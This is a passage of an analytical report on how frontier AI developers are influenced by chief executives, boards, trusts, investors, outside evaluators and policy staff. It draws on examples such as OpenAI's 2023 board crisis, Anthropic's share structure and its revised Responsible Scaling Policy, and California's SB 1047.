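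On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

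None of those three measures limits how fast a company may train its models, so Meta and Nvidia could sign even though their chief executives had just argued against slowing down. Trump could also sign without reversing himself. In effect, he accepted a version of Amodei's first step but not the second. The executives' direct access to the president apparently got them a common procedure, but no permission to coordinate on pace.

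Some action has followed the accord. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). In November OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its outside assessors. Amodei and Altman had first promised evaluators 17 days before the accord, so it can't have caused those promises. Its main effect may be on companies that had promised nothing, such as Meta and Nvidia. It also gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's own.

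David Sacks, a former Trump official, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they only wanted to capture their regulators. This is a reasonable test of sincerity, but it ignores the companies' stated reason for wanting government help. By 30 November, Amodei, whose company had signed the voluntary accord, was saying that only a law could ensure wide compliance (quoted in UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

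### What happened to the evaluators

Anthropic took 33 days to put its promise into practice. On 15 October it said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

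The negotiations were difficult. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. The companies also choose who evaluates them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic reduces one conflict of interest by separating the embedded team from METR's other work with the company, so that METR researchers on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

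METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has a narrower assignment and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI took 65 days to respond and offered less than Amodei had called for. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors with separate assignments. METR has two assignments, both on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to ITPro, Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests of how models behave. The longest published term is Apollo Research's four months, whereas Amodei had called for permanent evaluators.

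The main complaint is that assessors have too little access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

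Altman's promise is nevertheless the best evidence in this episode that one chief executive influenced another. He adopted Amodei's idea within hours, including the employee-like access, and no accident that week would explain the choice. Over the next two months, lawyers and worries about intellectual property weakened the promise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic hasn't delivered the full access it offered either.

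### Whether anyone slowed down

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

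METR had been working on this report since 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, so it was not the first result of the embedded-evaluator pledge. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the project had begun well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The project's terms were also weaker than the pledge's, because Anthropic could remove non-public information. METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

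The report supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down and shows that his own company was a good example of it. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders could therefore see no slowdown in the first weeks after he called for one, though this doesn't prove he was insincere, because much of the work must have started before 12 September. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework.

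Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October that it had delayed a new model's pretraining (the long and expensive first stage of training) by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had moved the start from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and he said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

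If the delay is real, it is a change in conduct. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone knows the original date and will decide when the work is good enough. But the blogger accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus came out ten days before METR's report, so criticism of that report can't have caused the delay. Amodei's beliefs are the most likely explanation, perhaps along with a wish to show that his September appeal was serious.

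Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment and proposed that the law require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The gap fits the concession rule, since a wait hurts a company much less if its rivals must wait too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous capabilities are six generations of models away once AI starts to improve itself, in which case the waits would add 84 days.

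Altman answered within hours again. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold. They did not match the six weeks or the 14 days, but OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has improved over time. This information is commercially sensitive, and rivals and regulators can use it to check how fast the company is progressing.

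Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he raised the lower speed to 85. Gene Munster, an investor who expects AI stocks to keep rising, predicted in September that any slowdown would be like going from 200 miles an hour to 195.

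## Boards, trusts and investors

A board of directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to speed up or slow down AI development. Under American company law, directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and must approve the company's largest commitments, such as a merger, an issue of new shares or, usually, a huge contract for computing power. A board could, for example, order a delay to a training run and replace an executive who refused.

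But directors work part-time, and they depend on managers for information, on staff to carry out their decisions, and on investors for capital. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had trouble with all three groups within five days.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which the charity's board controlled. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first investors. The directors had a duty to the charity's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Microsoft later committed about $13 billion but had no board seat and no vote. Few boards of large technology companies have been so independent of investors, at least formally.

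OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

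The directors had little information of their own. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had found out about the release of ChatGPT on Twitter. Their case against Altman came largely from two of his colleagues. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, and that most of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board never published the evidence, so employees and investors had only one vague sentence explaining why it had fired a chief executive they knew.

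Murati became interim chief executive but wanted Altman back, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. They included Murati and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days before he signed.

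The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat.

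### Why formal power failed

The directors could legally have refused. According to the employees' letter, they had even told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". Microsoft's offer made that position hard to maintain. A mass resignation alone would have scattered the researchers among several companies and probably slowed their work, but the offer would have let most of them continue the same research at a company whose directors answer to shareholders. The charity would then have lost its influence over the technology without making it any safer.

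The employees' letter was credible because Microsoft, a rich company, had promised to hire everyone who signed it, and Microsoft had reason to make the offer because the staff were willing to go.

OpenAI's board was apparently not trying to slow AI development when it dismissed Altman, so the episode doesn't show that a board can't. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's account differs a little, since she also complained that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They could have prepared staff and investors for it and published their reasons.

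If a board stopped a large training run, even after preparing well, researchers who disagreed could take jobs with rivals, and investors could fund those rivals instead. A board is in a stronger position when many of the company's staff already share its concern.

### What investors and officials got from OpenAI

OpenAI's investors could change its structure without votes by attaching conditions to new money. They wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. In October 2024, they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year.

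In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to satisfy its investors. The business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The charity would own shares in the business but no longer control it.

Two overlapping campaigns opposed OpenAI's restructuring plan. A coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked the state's attorney general to investigate and to protect the charity's assets from commercial use. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to keep the charity in control. Attorneys general supervise charities, and either of these two could have sued to block the restructuring.

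On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Taylor, by then the chair, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, on these main terms:

- The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the company and can replace them. It owns about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.
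- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and can halt the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe meetings of the company's board but is not a member.
- OpenAI stays in California and gives the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

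OpenAI published a plan and then reversed its most important part. This is one of the clearest cases of outsiders changing a frontier developer's plans. The company credited the people who had put pressure on it, and no accident or rival's move explains the reversal. The new arrangement has lasted more than a year.

Investors set a deadline of 31 December 2025 to force OpenAI to restructure, which probably also gave the attorneys general more leverage, because they could delay the restructuring. A lawsuit could have dragged on past the deadline and put up to $20 billion of SoftBank's funding at risk. Leaving the charity in control was a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI, since the investors still got their uncapped shares.

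The coalition won only a partial victory. Under the old structure, the charity was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps, which would have been worth an enormous amount if AI became as valuable as OpenAI predicts. It gave that up for a 26% stake and a right to more shares if the company's value grows enough. The two boards are also barely separate. At the outset, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

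The attorneys general obtained what this report calls a procedural concession. The committee's power to halt a release will affect OpenAI's conduct if the committee uses it, or if executives hold back a model because they expect the committee to block it. California's attorney general evidently considered the agreement insufficient, since he sued OpenAI in November 2026.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, tried to stop the restructuring in court. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise to run OpenAI as a charity. In February 2025 he also led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, and the board refused. The next month a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to pause the restructuring while the case continued.

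The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders were free to abandon their original promise.

Musk may still have had some effect. His bid set a public price for control of the charity, which made it harder to transfer that control cheaply, and his lawsuit made internal emails and Sutskever's testimony public. But he runs a rival developer, so other opponents of the restructuring had reason to avoid associating with him. The attorneys general got more through negotiation than he did through a trial, mainly because the law gives them authority over charities that a donor usually lacks.

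### What shareholders achieve at other companies

Investors in a listed company can talk to its managers privately, propose resolutions at the annual meeting, or try to replace directors. Researchers have measured the first two.

Investors occasionally change what a company does by talking to it privately. In *Active Ownership*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) used a large asset manager's internal records to study its 2,152 attempts to influence 613 listed American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. Of these attempts, 18% succeeded. Over the following year, shares in companies that made the requested change returned about 7 percentage points more than those of similar-sized companies. Unsuccessful attempts made no difference to the share price.

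Success was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and could afford the change, which fits the concession rule. On environmental and social issues, cooperation among several investors also helped. But the asset manager chose its own targets and judged its own success, so some of these companies might have changed anyway. Good management could also explain the higher returns, by making a company both more open to suggestions and more profitable.

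Shareholder resolutions can get companies to disclose more. In *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (2021), Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan followed large American companies in the S&P 500 from 2010 to 2016. These companies disclosed more about their climate risks after shareholders filed environmental resolutions. The effect was larger when institutional investors filed them, and largest when those institutions tended to hold shares for a long time. Investors also valued companies more highly after they disclosed these risks.

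Investors don't choose their targets at random either, so part of the effect may come from picking companies that were ready to disclose. A company that describes its climate risks also hasn't necessarily reduced its emissions. The equivalent disclosure for an AI developer would be a published safety report, the demand that was easy to meet in the invented example earlier.

One well-known attempt to replace directors was made at the oil company Exxon by Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of Exxon's shares. The fund argued that Exxon had wasted money on expensive projects and had no credible plan for a world that burns less oil. In May 2021 it won three of the 12 board seats because the big index-fund managers and several public pension funds voted for some of its candidates. Exxon had lost $22 billion the year before, so investors who didn't care about the climate also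 had reason to be unhappy.

Exxon did spend more on low-carbon projects afterwards. Early in 2021 it planned to invest $3 billion in them by 2025, and by the end of 2024 it was planning up to $30 billion by 2030. A year later it cut that figure to about $20 billion. It also kept expanding its main business. Total capital spending rose from about $17 billion in 2021 to about $28 billion in 2024, still below the $31 billion it spent in 2019. In 2024 Exxon also completed its roughly $60 billion purchase of Pioneer, a large American shale oil producer.

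High oil prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain much of this, and nobody knows what the old board would have done. Still, replacing three of the 12 directors didn't get Exxon to move away from oil. Exxon also became more aggressive towards shareholders. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to keep their climate resolution off the ballot, and they withdrew it.

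### Who controls Anthropic

No hedge fund could do the same at a frontier developer. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together have just over half at its parent company, Alphabet. Musk has a majority at SpaceX, which owns xAI, and the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors.

Anthropic has a more complicated arrangement, which became public when it prepared to sell shares. It began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock market debut, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. It has five classes of shares, which Financial Express sets out:

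| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | The seven co-founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters | None |
| A | Public investors, and founders as individuals | The other 49.9% of votes on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters | Yes |
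| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's trust picks four of the company's seven directors and can block some major decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The article also criticizes the secrecy of some of the trust's rules. NDTV Profit notes that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves and would have to do it through the directors they elect.

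The co-founders' 50.1% applies to the election of the remaining directors and to shareholder proposals. Each founder has one vote on how to use the shared block. They also own about 10% of the company as individuals, which probably brings them to around 55% of the general vote. Public investors can propose a resolution, but it can't pass if the founders are united against it.

Anthropic told investors on the first page of its prospectus that it counts as a "controlled company". It also warned that its voting structure will limit the influence of institutions and small investors, and make it harder to take over the company or remove its directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. A hostile bidder can't buy control, and a fund like Engine No. 1 can't win board seats. Index funds, whose votes mattered so much at Exxon, will have little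 say, even though they may buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Anthropic's structure excludes people who want more caution as well as people who want more profit. Neither a pension fund worried about AI risk nor a hedge fund that wants faster releases can force a vote through. Either can still talk to managers privately, but managers have less reason to listen to a shareholder who can't threaten them with a vote. Anyone who wants to influence Anthropic through its formal structure has to persuade its directors, its seven founders or its trustees (the company intends to have five).

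### Whether the trust could overrule the founders

Like OpenAI's old board, Anthropic's trust has formal power over a company whose staff and founders could resist it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust under the company's rules. If he is right, employees who sided with the founders wouldn't need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did.

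That means a foolish decision by the trust couldn't easily wreck the company. But it also makes the trust weakest when critics would most want it to act, which is when the founders and most of the staff want to build something dangerous. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

The trust will matter more when the founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough of them have gone. After most of them have left and their special share has disappeared, directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. American companies once used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a bidder needs at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Most large American companies now elect every director each year.

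For now, the founders are also involved in choosing directors. Nasdaq doesn't require a controlled company to have a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Both are experienced executives, but neither made his career in AI research, so they will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators tell them.

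### How markets reacted to the call for a slowdown

Shareholders without votes can still sell their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and reduces the value of its employees' shares, so selling is one way investors might punish a developer that slows down. Amodei's September essay offered a first test of whether they would, but an imperfect one because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time.

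On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 5.86%. Nvidia lost 3.36%, Intel 5.59% and the chip designer Marvell 7.32% (정, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*, 2026). The broader Nasdaq Composite fell only 0.56%. SoftBank lost 11% (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026), but Altman had just ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, which was bad news for OpenAI's investors regardless of the pace of AI.

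The large companies that buy the chips did better. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that by late that morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained to her that if AI progress slows, these companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already have, so their spending falls while their revenue keeps growing. He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged.

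If he is right, shareholders at Google and Meta may put less pressure on executives to keep racing than many people assume. But the evidence is thin. Meta's shares had been down more than 1.4% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*, so the price reversed direction within hours. Shares in Amazon, another big buyer of chips, fell.

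Oil was also above $100 a barrel that day, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate two days later. Higher rates hurt chip companies in particular, because data centres are built with borrowed money. The slowdown call therefore probably explains only part of the 5.86%, and there is no good way to estimate how much.

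The fall was also short. By Thursday 17 September Intel had reached its highest price in more than two months, and Nvidia had risen for three days in a row, according to Mint's *Chip stocks surge*. Chip shares fell further on two later occasions, for other reasons:

| Dates in 2026 | Chip index | Main explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | −5.9% in one day | Calls for a slowdown; oil and interest rates |
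| Eight sessions to 16 October | −15.7% | Cost of financing AI; interest rates |
| 5 November | −12% in one day | Democratic gains in the midterm elections |

The October figure comes from The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back*. The November figure comes from NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD Lead Chip Stock Rebound After Wall Street's Worst Tech Selloff*, which attributes the fall largely to fears of tougher AI rules and delays to data centres. Investors apparently took the prospect of hostile legislators more seriously than an appeal from industry leaders.

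One reason may be that investors doubted the appeal. Luria noted that no developer had announced a moratorium on training, and he wouldn't believe they were slowing down until they announced one. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and other developers to use any pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. The September figures therefore can't show how investors would react to a slowdown they believed in.

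Anthropic's own share sale is slightly better evidence. Investors lowered their estimates of the company's value in the weeks after it disclosed in its prospectus a delay to its next large training run, but technology shares were also falling generally at the time. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested, and they closed at about $97 on the first day. The delay evidently didn't scare investors away, though a delay of six months or a year might have.

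### Money already promised

Anthropic now has so much cash that investors can't easily pressure it by threatening to withhold money. Its suppliers may have more influence. Alongside the public sale, Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times. All seven sell chips or computing power to the AI industry, so they profit when developers buy more of it. They can press Anthropic to buy more without a vote on its board, because it can't train its models without what they sell.

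Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, or nearly 12 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. It can meet those commitments only if it grows much larger. The payments are spread over many years, and Anthropic might resell capacity it didn't need, so it could afford a delay of a few weeks. A long slowdown would be harder to afford, even if the founders, the trust and the board all wanted one.

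## Policy staff

Founders and directors may agree that a dangerous model needs safeguards, but policy staff do most of the work of determining which safeguards to use, which models they apply to, and who will check. Outsiders who want a detailed rule therefore usually deal with policy staff.

Policy staff at AI developers include lobbyists, who deal with legislators and regulators, and governance staff, who write internal rules such as safety frameworks. Policy staff in government include officials, who draft and enforce regulations, and legislative aides, who advise politicians on which bills to support.

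### From a demand to a rule

A demand can reach a company as a bill, a government consultation, a research paper or a private request from an official. Policy staff ask engineers and lawyers what meeting it would involve, compare it with what the company already does, and try to find out what rivals will do. They then draft a response, perhaps an amendment to the bill or a new clause in the safety framework, which executives accept, change or reject. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

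The influence of policy staff therefore comes from choosing which demands reach executives, and in what form.

In a 1995 study, the management scholars Martin Meznar and Douglas Nigh surveyed 110 large American companies about two kinds of public affairs work. "Buffering" means trying to change what society or the government expects of the company, for example by lobbying against a bill. "Bridging" means changing the company to meet those expectations. Companies often did both. The more powerful ones did more buffering, while bridging depended more on the values of top managers.

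*Public affairs perceptions and practices* (Johnson and Meznar, 2005) surveyed 74 of these companies again ten years later. Trade associations were still their most common way of influencing politics, and public relations campaigns were the only tactic whose use had clearly grown. Both surveys relied on public affairs officers to describe their own work, and both long predate today's AI developers. But if the finding about managers' values still holds, an outsider's proposal has a better chance with policy staff whose chief executive already shares the concern behind it.

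### How the safety framework spread

The safety framework is probably the most successful idea that outsiders have passed to developers through policy staff. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the group was called ARC Evals, proposed that a developer should state in advance:

- which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue
- which protections it needs to handle them
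- how it will test for them
- whether it is prepared to pause if its protections fall behind
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

Responsible scaling policies appealed to people who disagreed about the danger of AI. Those who were worried would get a pause if tests found something alarming, and those who thought the worry premature could continue development until then. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (Lifland, 2023) collected early responses to the policies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called them "pauses done right", but another writer called them "risk management done wrong".

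Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published the proposal. The two developed together, since METR had been consulting "several parties" about the idea. METR credited much of the idea to Paul Christiano, a researcher who founded its parent organisation, and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the wording. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The idea came from outside the company, but Karnofsky was closer to its leadership than most outsiders are.

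OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks before another summit in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks shortly before the Paris summit. The timing suggests that they were responding to the deadline, because no accident or action by a rival explains why all three would publish at once.

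### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Some small changes made the policy easier for the company to meet. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard.

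The largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came in February 2026. On 10 February, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the pledge to pause if its protections were inadequate.

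Anthropic gave two main reasons, according to GovAI. The first was that less responsible companies could take the lead if it slowed down alone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The second was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or a pause.

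The concession rule explains the timing fairly well. Companies gave up almost nothing by promising to pause in 2023, when the dangerous capabilities were still some way off, but they stood to give up much more as models approached the thresholds. The second reason is also plausible, but a company could instead have removed that incentive by letting an outsider decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

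METR anticipated the problem of competition, and its proposal allowed a developer to continue in some cases if rivals' models posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe. A company can instead revise its policy without making these admissions.

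Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Karnofsky, who had since joined the company and led the work on the new version, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on that piece recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited the commenter to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. These accounts are compatible, because the text allowed changes and some staff apparently described it as firmer than it was.

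The revisions also added some outside checks. Version 3.0 introduced published risk reports on all of Anthropic's deployed models. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of these reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's training pause and delay later that year came after the company had dropped the pledge, so the policy's wording may have mattered less than the beliefs of the company's leaders.

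### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Governments can also ask companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Nine other companies joined later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The companies scored about 53% on average.

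| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which is too high to fit the individual scores it reports.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

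Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Several scored full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either.

A zero may also mean that a company kept its security measures secret, so the study measures disclosure better than conduct. It has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody had arranged to monitor the commitments, and the study came two years later, so a company risked little by ignoring them.

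### California's SB 1047

Companies' policy staff also change what governments demand. Senate Bill 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down.

In July Anthropic's policy staff wrote that the company would support the bill if legislators amended it. They objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred and to a new state agency for frontier models. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes but largely let companies decide how to prevent them.

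In August Wiener accepted amendments that removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause one. Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, though Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. Dario Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he wasn't certain.

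This is good evidence that a developer's staff can change the text of a bill, because the amendments followed within weeks and matched specific requests. Anthropic was not solely responsible, since investors, academics and other companies had also complained. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress opposed the bill. Despite the amendments, Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security. Opponents had made similar arguments, but it is hard to know whether those arguments persuaded him or justified a decision he preferred anyway.

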